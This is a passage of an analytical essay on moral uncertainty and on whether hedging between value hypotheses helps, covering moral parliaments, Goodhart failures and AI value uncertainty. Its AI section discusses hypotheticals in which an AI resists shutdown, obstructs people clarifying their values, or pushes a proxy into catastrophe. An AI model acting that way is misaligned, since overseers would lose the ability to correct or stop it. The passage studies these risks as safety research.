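When each hypothesis has a threshold of 0.7, neither representative can achieve anything alone. B's representative, who has 0.4, would lose nothing by giving 0.1 to A's, but would gain nothing either. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one representative is indifferent between two uses of his money, and they count either use as appropriate. On that reading, the marketplace permits the split that neither hypothesis values, but doesn't require it.

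A lottery would again help both representatives, but they would toss a fair coin despite their unequal shares, because neither gets anything if they fail to agree. Once the credence in A reaches 0.70, A's representative can meet the threshold alone and has no reason to accept the lottery. Raising that credence from 0.69 to 0.70 therefore cuts B's chance of funding from one-half to zero.

Some people dislike leaving moral decisions to chance. If someone has 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others, a proportional lottery gives them a 10% chance of doing it. One of the marketplace's three inventors finds this plausible, while another finds it very unattractive. The inventors therefore offer a second version for choices between separate options, in which the agent takes the option most likely to win the lottery. If the choice is between funding A and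 funding B, the agent funds A, as it would if it maximised expected value.

### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggests another way to combine theories, which is to imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the agent does what they decide. A person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom thinks this avoids the "dangerous and unstable extremism" of following one theory in everything.

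The parliament uses a trick to protect minorities. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, explain that delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. If the delegates knew this, a majority would have no reason to bargain.

This parliament handles the test problem well. Suppose first that value grows with the square root of resources. Without a deal, A's delegates expect an average score of 0.6 and B's expect 0.4. Any split that gives A between 36% and 84% of the budget gives both sides a higher score than that, so they have good reason to compromise.

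With squared value, A's delegates need at least 77% of the budget to match what they expect from the vote, and B's need at least 63%. No split satisfies both, so the delegates vote for their own causes and A wins by 60 votes to 40. With thresholds, the delegates also reject every worthless split. The parliament therefore splits the budget when returns diminish but gives it all to one cause when they increase, without any delegate having to compare scores between theories.

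Newberry and Ord argue that maximising expected value is bad at finding compromises. They suggest that when each of two options is excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other, something in between would often be more appropriate. Suppose a compromise scores 0.55 under both A and B, while each extreme option scores 1 under one theory and 0 under the other. With a credence of 0.6 in A, someone who maximises expected value chooses A's favourite, which has an expected value of 0.60, over the compromise, which has 0.55. In the parliament, 40 of A's delegates could agree with all 40 of B's to vote for the compromise. A's average score would rise from 0.60 to 0.64 and B's from 0.40 to 0.44, and the compromise would win by 80 votes to 20.

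Such a deal is possible only if the compromise's two scores add up to more than 1. The even split with squared value scores 0.25 under each hypothesis, for a total of 0.5, so no group of delegates from the two sides could agree to it without at least one side losing. Newberry and Ord's criticism therefore does not support the bad split.

### Worldview diversification

Some large donors already divide their money between moral outlooks. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out an approach called worldview diversification. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe the organisation as splitting its credence between several "worldviews", which combine moral and factual positions, and giving some of its resources to each. They find the stated rationale for this approach somewhat imprecise.

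If the shares match the credences, this approach scores 0.28 when value is the square of the share, and 0 when the thresholds are 0.7. The danger is smaller for a donor with billions of dollars, because even a small share can pay for many complete projects. A worldview whose share is too small for any project could also borrow from another and repay it later.

*The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* gives a philosophical argument for proportional giving, but it excludes this problem by assuming that neither of the donor's theories is "risk loving". Under this assumption, a certain donation is at least as good, on each theory, as a gamble with the same average donation, a condition that squared value violates.

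### Trading one issue for another

An agent facing several decisions may be able to avoid bad splits by considering the decisions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to work on extinction risks. She gives equal credence to total utilitarianism, under which the choice about the money matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the choice about killing does.

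| Jenny's choices | Score under utilitarianism | Score under common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny applies the bargaining rule to each issue separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the average score is zero under both theories. If she applies it to both issues at once, she follows each theory on the issue where it assigns higher stakes, and she scores 9 under both. Maximising expected value on the scale in the table gives the same result whether she takes the issues together or separately.

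Considering separate budgets together works too, as it did for separate regions. With squared value, an agent that applies the weighted Nash product to five budgets one at a time splits each 60/40. If it considers all five together, it gives three whole budgets to A and two to B. With two budgets considered together, maximin and minimax regret would give one to each hypothesis. Worldview diversification can also produce this kind of division, but only if its managers let one worldview give up money in one area for more in another.

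Newberry and Ord admit that this creates a dilemma for the parliament. If it takes decisions one at a time, it can choose a sequence that is worse than another according to every theory. Combining a lifetime's decisions would avoid this, but nobody could work out what to choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise the same objection to bargaining, since any choice of how many decisions to combine seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent should consider all the plans it can decide on now. Jenny should therefore decide both of her questions at once, since she can easily do so.

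### Which compromises people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested whether the sum or the Nash product better matches people's idea of a good compromise. They asked adults in the United States to choose among three health proposals that would affect three groups of equal size. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for every group. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), and the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

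When the two rules disagreed, 116 of 216 answers (54%) from participants who saw only the numbers matched the product rule, and 37 (17%) matched the sum rule. Among participants who also saw charts, between 67% and 76% of answers matched the product rule and between 11% and 18% matched the sum rule. Participants also preferred the product rule's option to the one that helps the worst-off group as much as possible.

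Participants found the numbers alone difficult, so the results with charts are more informative. In scenarios where the sum and the product selected the same option, only 42% of answers without charts matched it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. With charts, between 64% and 76% matched. Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. It favoured the product when the rules disagreed, but did no better than chance in several of the tests where they agreed.

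These experiments are weak evidence for splitting a budget between value hypotheses. The main scenarios used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101, so an equal compromise gave every group either at least half the maximum or almost nothing. A more relevant test would offer a choice between $5 for each of three groups and $101 for one group with $1 for each of the other two. The first option has the larger product (125 to 101), while the second has the larger sum (103 to 15). Moore and colleagues also kept every amount at 1 or above because the product does not work below that, so the experiments left out the zeros that thresholds produce.

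A group of people also differs from a hypothesis in that real people lose out when a policy gives their group nothing, but no value is lost when an agent gives a false hypothesis nothing. Moore and colleagues note that the same formulas apply to conflicts within one person's mind, but that the assumptions behind them may not.

### When a small change moves the whole budget

Betting makes an agent sensitive to small errors because a small fall in A's credence can move the whole budget to B, with squared value as with linear value. If the agent acts only once, a mistake matters little, because staying with A at a credence of 0.49 loses just 0.02 in expected value. The loss can be much larger if the agent spends its budget gradually. An agent that spends half on A and then switches to B ends up with the even split, which scores 0.25 under both hypotheses.

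An agent that understands this won't switch so easily. Once it has spent half the budget on A, spending the rest on A has an expected value equal to its credence in A, while switching has an expected value of 0.25. It should therefore continue with A unless its credence in A falls below one-quarter.

Changing the scale has similar effects to changing the credences. Suppose the agent multiplies all of B's scores by some number. With squared value, raising that number past 1.5 shifts everything from A to B. With square-root value, raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 only lowers A's share from 53% to 47%.

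In Mining Safari, the best option can depend on how the two views' scores are scaled. If a giraffe's life is worth the same on both views, blocking the canaries' shaft has an expected value of 12.5 and blocking neither has 12, so the rescuer should save the canaries. If each view's scores instead run from 0 to 1, blocking neither is best, with an expected value of 0.80 compared to 0.75 for blocking either shaft.

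Using the available options to set the scale creates another problem. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals matter morally.

| Proposal | Score if all species count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Testing random chemicals on rats | −50 | 0 |

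Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two views and rescales each so that its worst available proposal scores 0 and its best scores 1. Without the rat experiments, the disease project wins with an expected value of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for cash. Once someone proposes the experiments, cash wins by 0.93 to 0.91, although nobody would choose the experiments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by using only options on the Pareto boundary to set the scale.

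MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the scale matters for the long-term future. They compare three utilitarian views. The first puts no limit on value, the second limits only how good outcomes can be, and the third limits both how good and how bad they can be. An agent with equal credence in the three must choose between two options. The safety-focused option gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of an ideal future and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option gives a 70% chance of an ideal future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a terrible future.

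One scale treats the gap between extinction (0) and the best feasible future (1) as equal for all three views. On this scale, the safety-focused option averages 0.53 and the upside-focused one about −333. The upside-focused average is so low because the terrible future scores −10,000 under the view that limits only good outcomes.

A second scale gives each view's scores the same variance across possible outcomes. This makes the two options nearly equal, with safety slightly ahead. A third scale compares the views in pairs. The view without limits and the view that limits only good outcomes seem to agree about how bad suffering is, so the scale matches their scores for bad futures. For the two views that limit good outcomes, it matches scores for good futures. On this scale, the upside-focused option is worth about ten times as much as the safety-focused one.

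MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first scale because it depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this scale would have had to cut the weight of the view without limits to less than a billionth of its previous value in familiar decisions. Scoring every hypothesis from 0 to 1 by what a budget can achieve has the same weakness, since a hypothesis's weight then depends on the size of the budget.

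### Waiting to learn more

An agent may be able to learn more before choosing between betting and hedging. If it could learn for certain which hypothesis was true before spending anything, it would score 1. With squared value, its best score without learning is 0.60, so the information is worth 0.40. With square-root value, hedging yields 0.72, so the information is worth 0.28.

| Value | Best expected value without learning | Worth of certainty | Largest share of budget worth giving up for it |
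|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.72 | 0.28 | 48% |
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% |
| Square | 0.60 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Thresholds of 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 30% |

The last column reverses the order of the square-root and squared cases. An agent with increasing returns gains more from certainty, but the share of its budget worth spending to get it is smaller, because a smaller budget lowers its score sharply. If research took 10% of the budget and settled the question, the final score with squared value would be 0.81, still well above 0.60. With thresholds, research doesn't lower the score until it uses more than 30% of the budget, after which the agent can't meet either threshold.

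Weak evidence may be worthless to an agent that will bet on a single hypothesis. Suppose a test identifies the true hypothesis 60% of the time. If the result favors A, the agent funds A, as it would have without the test. If the result favors B, the agent's credences become equal, so it gains nothing by switching. With square-root value, the same test is worth about 0.01 because the agent can adjust its split slightly. A test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.20 with squared value and 0.11 with square-root value.

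MacAskill thinks that committing now to one vision of an ideal future would be a great mistake, because people know so little about what the best futures would be like. He suggests aiming first for "viatopia", a state of society from which people can reach a near-best future. In a viatopia, the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection.

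However, more reflection won't necessarily bring people closer to the truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to walking. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close, but after a hundred miles, even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. If careful thinkers who start with similar values reach opposite conclusions, they can't all be right. Reflection may then resemble the 60% test more than the 80% one, and an agent that waits could use up resources and still have to bet.

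## Would an AI system uncertain about human values act moderately?

An AI system that acts for people will also have to choose between betting and hedging, since nobody can write down everything people value. Armstrong proposes that its designers tell it that its account of human values is uncertain. If the system also takes into account that those values have diminishing returns, maximising expected value should be enough to prevent Goodhart failures.

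Whether an AI system uncertain about human values would act moderately depends on the four conditions listed earlier, which include normalised scores and a true hypothesis among the candidates. Armstrong thinks it will be hardest to make sure that the true hypothesis carries no penalty on its credence.

### What designers can tell an AI

The designers start with their best guess about human values and add an estimate of how wrong it might be. The AI then improves that estimate by watching how they revise their guess. In a variant of his grid example, Armstrong imagines designers who first think people value one in twelve unfamiliar objects. After the robot has crushed too many, they raise the figure to one in nine and then to one in six, where they stop. The robot infers that they always guess too low and raises its own figure straight to one in three, which is correct.

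Even very general knowledge can help an AI avoid blindly maximising a proxy. *All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a factory whose owner wants nails, while the AI's proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal. If the AI thinks the proxy is as likely to be too high as too low for any plan, the errors cancel and the AI maximises the proxy. If it also knows that maximising the proxy would leave the owner worse off than some default plan, the errors no longer cancel, so the proxy alone doesn't determine its choice.

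One commenter pointed out that the AI might then find a different plan with an equally inflated score, and this knowledge would not help it judge that plan. Armstrong conceded that a single bit of information is of limited help.

Designers can also tell the AI that value is fragile. A second version of the problem in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* has 1,005 variables, and value equals the lowest level among the 105 that people care about. If no variables are stiff, the AI raises all 1,005 to about 1.0. With 40 stiff variables, the chance that people care about none of them is only about 1.4%, so the AI has to raise those too, and every variable ends up at about 0.62. Armstrong considers this behaviour much closer to what people would want.

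An AI that knew which 105 variables mattered could have raised each of them to about 3.1 if none were stiff. Without that knowledge, it still achieves about a third of the possible value. If each variable instead counted for nothing below a level of 2, spreading effort over all 1,005 would achieve nothing. The AI could bring 250 variables up to that level, but there is practically no chance that these would include all the ones people care about. In that case neither hedging nor betting helps much, and the AI needs more information.

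### Replies from Demski, Wei Dai and Shah

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks why averaging several slightly wrong value functions should produce anything better than another slightly wrong one. He warns that a plan can score well on average but badly under the true hypothesis. Suppose an AI has ten equally likely hypotheses. A familiar plan scores 0.85 under all of them, while a strange plan scores 1 under nine and 0 under the tenth, which is true. The strange plan has the higher expected value, 0.90, so the AI chooses it and achieves nothing of value. Demski expects strong optimisation to find such plans, because there are far more strange plans than familiar ones.

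A short calculation shows how much protection credence gives. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the true hypothesis has credence w. Its ideal outcome has an expected value of at least w, so the AI will choose another outcome only if that is worth at least w as well. The other hypotheses can contribute at most 1 − w to this. The true hypothesis must contribute the rest, which means that its score is at least

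2 − 1/w.

If the AI has a credence of 0.9 in the true hypothesis, the outcome is guaranteed to score at least 0.89 by that hypothesis. At a credence of 0.6 the guarantee falls to 0.33, and at one half or below there is none. This result holds for value functions of any shape, including those with thresholds, but an AI with many hypotheses is unlikely to have such high credence in the true one.

Demski mentions the weighted product of scores as an alternative because an AI using it would never reduce one hypothesis's score to zero for the sake of the others if it could avoid it. This is the weighted Nash product with a disagreement point of zero. In the squared-value case, it yields less than half of what a bet would.

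Demski also objects that the usual defence of expected value assumes that the AI's credences are sound and that the truth is among its hypotheses. *AISC team report*, a later analysis from the research programme AI Safety Camp, accepts that perfect credences would avoid Goodhart's law as far as the AI's knowledge allows. But the initial credences are hard to specify, and updating them takes too much computation.

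Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked how Armstrong's AI would discover a mistake that its designers made with full confidence. If they assign zero value to some kind of computation that is in fact terrible, and express no doubt about it, the AI will have no doubt either. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was aspirational.

Wei Dai also worried about waste. Armstrong said that the AI would never fully resolve its uncertainty, so it would go on serving values that people don't have. If it divides its resources evenly among ten hypotheses, the true one gets 0.32 of its maximum value if value grows with the square root of resources, 0.10 if it grows linearly, and 0.01 if it grows with the square. Armstrong considers the loss acceptable, especially if human values have diminishing returns. Wei Dai replied that people would need to be able to shut the AI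 down before it used up most of the universe's resources. The AI might resist this, and might even obstruct their efforts to clarify their values. He argued that if people could reliably shut it down, their safety would come mostly from that ability.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Armstrong considers an AI that can't learn anything more about what people want. If it can learn, it will almost always do better by gathering information than by treating its current average as a fixed goal. Armstrong agreed. But learning may only postpone the problem. Demski argues that the AI will eventually reach a point where further investigation isn't worthwhile or can't distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, and it will then optimise whatever mixture is left.

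Flo, who summarised Armstrong's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with most of it but thought predicting how returns diminish would be especially hard. Errors in this prediction can make the proposal fail even if the AI's credences are sensible.

### Fast-growing hypotheses

Suppose an AI is 99.9% confident that value is the square root of the resources devoted to one purpose. It has a credence of 0.1% that value is the square of the resources devoted to another. If it divides R units and gives a of them to the first purpose, the expected value is

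0.999√a + 0.001(R − a)².

With fewer than about 89 units of resources, the AI gives everything to the more likely hypothesis. With slightly more, it gives nearly nine-tenths of its resources to the unlikely one.

| Total units | Units for the square-root hypothesis | Fraction of that hypothesis's possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 7.3 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.02% |

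As the AI gains resources, it devotes fewer of them to the hypothesis it is almost sure of, even in absolute terms, because under the squared hypothesis each additional unit is worth more than the last. The AI ends up putting nearly everything toward a view it thinks is false, although this isn't a worthless compromise.

The unlikely hypothesis can have this effect even if its returns are linear rather than increasing. The AI then gives about 250,000 units to the square-root hypothesis and everything beyond that to the linear one. With a billion units, it would devote 99.975% of them to a hypothesis to which it assigns a probability of one in a thousand. Armstrong's confidence that human values have diminishing returns is therefore not enough by itself, because an AI with even a little doubt about this may act as if the returns didn't diminish.

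Armstrong recognises that an AI will put its effort into hypotheses that are easy to satisfy or that allow extremely high scores. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated most. He says normalisation removes the problem entirely, though every method introduces small distortions.

In the example, normalisation works if the AI rescales both hypotheses so that its whole budget scores 1 under each. It then gives everything to the square-root hypothesis, however large the budget is. But it has to rescale whenever the budget grows. Both functions already score 1 at a budget of one unit, so an AI that normalised them only once, at that budget, would behave exactly as the table shows. Repeated rescaling avoids this, but the weight on each hypothesis then depends on the size of the budget.

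### Misjudging the shape

Suppose the AI has normalised its scores and has the usual credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. If it expects value to grow with the square root of spending, it gives 0.69 of the budget to A and 0.31 to B. If it expects increasing returns or thresholds, it gives the whole budget to A.

| True shape of value | Split of 0.69 to 0.31 | Everything to A |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 0.72 | 0.60 |
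| Square | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Thresholds of 0.7 | 0 | 0.60 |

An AI that plans for diminishing returns loses nearly half of the available value if value is actually squared, and all of it if there are thresholds. An AI that bets loses only about a sixth if returns do diminish. If these are the only two plans, betting is better once the AI thinks that squared value is more than 31% likely, or that thresholds of 0.7 are more than 17% likely.

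An AI that accounts for its uncertainty about shape can do better than either plan. If it considers squared and square-root value equally likely, the best split gives A about 98% of the budget, for an expected value of 0.61. Thresholds are even easier to allow for if the AI knows where they might be. Raising A's share from 0.692 to 0.700 lowers expected value by less than 0.0001 if value follows a square root, and raises it by 0.60 if the thresholds are real. The zero in the table comes from missing a threshold by less than one percentage point, which an AI that knew about the threshold would never accept.

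*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2021) similarly distinguishes errors of kind from errors of degree. It sorts variables into those with roughly linear value, those necessary for anything else to matter (such as the existence of conscious minds), and those that become disastrous when they go negative (such as suffering). It assumes the AI has a list of candidates for each category and knows roughly how many are genuine.

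Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are necessary. Losing one candidate reduces expected value by 10%, so the AI will sacrifice it only if everything else improves by more than about 11%. If the AI believes that only 5 are necessary, it will accept an improvement of about 5%. That threshold is too low, but it still gives each candidate some protection. But if the AI treats a necessary variable as linear, it may reduce that variable to nothing in exchange for more of something else, and so lose all value.

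Armstrong also considers an AI that maximises the lowest score among its hypotheses. This AI never sacrifices anything that might be necessary, however unlikely that is. But if one such thing is already lost, the AI will give up almost everything else for the tiniest chance of restoring it. He concludes that anyone with a good argument for caution should build it into the hypotheses and then maximise expected value. This works for dangers that designers can describe, such as a possible threshold at 0.7, but helps less with dangers nobody has thought of.

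### When every hypothesis omits something

Hedging between an AI's hypotheses cannot protect something people value if none of those hypotheses includes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about such omissions depends on several assumptions.

Each attribute of the world has a lowest possible level, and raising any attribute uses more of the limited resources. Human utility is continuous and rises with every attribute. The AI's proxy rises with each attribute it includes, and the AI optimises the proxy without limit.

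If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest level, because otherwise the AI could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This alone doesn't prove the result is bad, since people might care very little about the omitted attributes.

The main theorem assumes compactness, which means that for every level of utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy the resource constraint form a closed and bounded set. This definition ignores the lower limits on attributes. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this assumption, optimising the proxy will push utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove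 that compactness is also necessary for this guarantee.

An example adapted from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) illustrates the theorem. In it, people value happiness x and beauty y equally, so utility is x + y. Reaching these levels takes 2^x + 2^y units, and 20 units are available. The best state has both x and y at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. An AI that maximizes only happiness sacrifices beauty completely.

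If beauty can't fall below 0, happiness and utility both reach 4.25. Lowering that minimum to −10 raises happiness only to 4.32 and reduces utility to −5.68, because the AI gives up ten units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, so utility falls without limit as the minimum for beauty is lowered further.

Hedging works very well here if even one hypothesis includes beauty. Suppose the AI has a credence of 1% that utility is x + y and 99% that it is x alone. With the floor at −10, the AI lowers beauty only to about −2.3, and utility is about 2.0 instead of −5.68. A small credence is enough to prevent most of the loss because, when beauty is very low, raising it reduces x only slightly.

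Neth raises two objections to the theorem. First, the theorem implies disaster only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible in reality. In the example with a floor of 0, an AI that starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, the theorem excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, although a proxy can clearly do harm under such a function.

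He suggests two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every best state includes more than the minimum of some omitted feature, so optimising the proxy never reaches a best state. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, for instance, utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

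Neth's conditions are easier to believe than compactness, but they guarantee less. Actual Balance implies only that the outcome will be worse than today, which could still leave a good deal of value. Neth also observes that machine-learning researchers sometimes check that a system does well on all of several proxies, but that these can all miss features nobody can measure.

An AI can know that its proxy omits something valuable and still not know when to stop maximizing the proxy. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* imagines a utility of x + 2y, a proxy that counts only x, and a limit of 20 on x + y. As the AI raises x from 2 to 10, y stays at 10 and utility rises from 22 to 30. Beyond that, each added unit of x displaces a unit of y, and utility falls to 20 by the time x reaches 20. If y were worth only half as much as x, the AI should keep raising x to 20. An AI that knew only that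 it had overlooked one good couldn't tell which case it was in.

A proxy can include every attribute and still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade these things off at the wrong rates. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, then for any state on the Pareto boundary, optimising some proxy of this kind leads there. For example, a restaurant can care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

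An average of functions that all rise with every attribute also rises with every attribute. It is therefore another proxy of the same kind, as Demski's first objection suggests, and the result still applies to it. But the result concerns which proxies exist, not which ones training is likely to produce. The paper acknowledges this, and describes one of its other catastrophic proxies as not particularly natural.

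Whether averaging helps depends on whether the hypotheses share their mistakes. In the paper's railway example, an AI controls two switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight and 0 to a crash. A faulty value function is identical except that it assigns 1 to the crash. An AI that divides its credence between the correct function and the faulty one will cause the crash only if its credence in the faulty one exceeds 0.9. If it has many hypotheses, and each ranks a different absurd outcome highest, it will rarely choose any of those outcomes by averaging. But if the hypotheses all came from the same incomplete data and all overrate the crash, their average will also overrate it.

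*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) identifies conditions under which virtually any fixed objective based only on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable AI to catastrophe. Designers could prevent this only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what they want. An unchanging credence-weighted mixture of value hypotheses is also a fixed objective of this kind, so hedging alone doesn't exempt an AI from this result.

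Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting an AI's capability by the right amount can produce valuable outcomes as well as prevent catastrophe. In their model, an incompetent AI is safe. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. An AI that hedges but optimises without limit lacks the protection of limited capability.

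Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend changing the proxy as the AI works. At each step, people tell the AI which attributes currently matter most and least to them, relative to the resources each requires, and the AI changes only those while holding the others constant. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that people would have to measure every attribute and its importance, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest policy, stopping the AI when things start to get worse. This requires only that people notice and that the AI lets them switch it off.

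### Evidence from machine learning

Developers often train AI systems on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness and brevity. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most such studies combine the rewards into a single score, often by a weighted sum. Before combining them, one recent method, GDPO, rescales how far each answer is above or below average on each reward. This stops a reward with large numbers from dominating the others, just as normalisation stops fast-growing hypotheses from dominating. Rescaling can't show whether half as much of something is worth half as much to people.

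Averaging can also happen when developers learn a single reward from people who disagree. Marklund and colleagues describe the common practice of fitting a model to people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Suppose half the raters like only short answers and half like only long ones, so medium answers please nobody. When they compare a short answer with a medium one, the raters who like short answers choose the short one and the others choose at random, so the short answer wins 75% of the time. A long answer beats a medium one equally often. The learned reward therefore ranks the medium answer last, and the AI avoids the worthless compromise.

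The danger comes from compromises that the raters never saw. If they compared only short answers with long ones, each would win half the time, and the model would have to estimate the value of a medium answer. A smooth estimate would rate it about as high as the others. Pairwise comparisons can also fail to identify a good compromise. If medium answers are everyone's close second choice, short and long answers each beat them exactly half the time. The learned reward is then the same for all three, although the medium answer would please everybody.

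The clearest experimental evidence comes from *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), which tested three learning methods on Deep Sea Treasure, a simple game with a tradeoff between the value of a treasure and the time a submarine needs to reach it. The weighted sum struggled to find compromises where the Pareto boundary bends inwards.

A second method, Chebyshev scalarisation, minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. It found several of these compromises. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of good trade-offs instead of combining the rewards, found most of them. It also settled after 60,000 steps, while the other two methods kept learning until about 150,000.

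*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems learn to allocate resources, also found weighted sums ineffective on such boundaries, and found a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff method to be the most robust alternative. Smoothing helps because the original method uses a maximum, which has sharp corners that slow down training, as the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) explains.

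These experiments don't show that hedging destroys value. The researchers consider the missing compromises a defect because a user might want one of them. But if the weights are credences in value hypotheses, a method that reaches these compromises may make the agent worse off.

With squared value and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the Tchebycheff method gives A about 65% of the budget. The expected value is 0.30, half that of giving A the whole budget. If each hypothesis instead has a threshold of 0.7, the method funds A fully because that leaves the smallest weighted shortfall. With equal weights, it would rank funding one hypothesis and funding neither equally. Training an AI to do well on the worst of several plausible rewards is a form of maximin and carries the same risks.

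Evidence from language models is harder to interpret. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports an experiment on weighting the data used to align a language model with several preferences, including verbosity. Algorithms that used a weighted sum explored the possible trade-offs irregularly, which the paper attributes to the complex relationship between a model's behaviour and its billions of parameters. That complexity makes a good solution hard to find, but it isn't evidence that people's values have increasing returns or thresholds, so the experiment only resembles the failure of hedging.

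Some systems face little conflict between objectives. *Harmony Harness* (2026) used the Tchebycheff method to improve harnesses, the software that connects a language model to its tools and tasks. On a secure-coding benchmark with two objectives, early rounds of the search produced two harnesses, each better on one objective, but by the last round a single harness was best on both.
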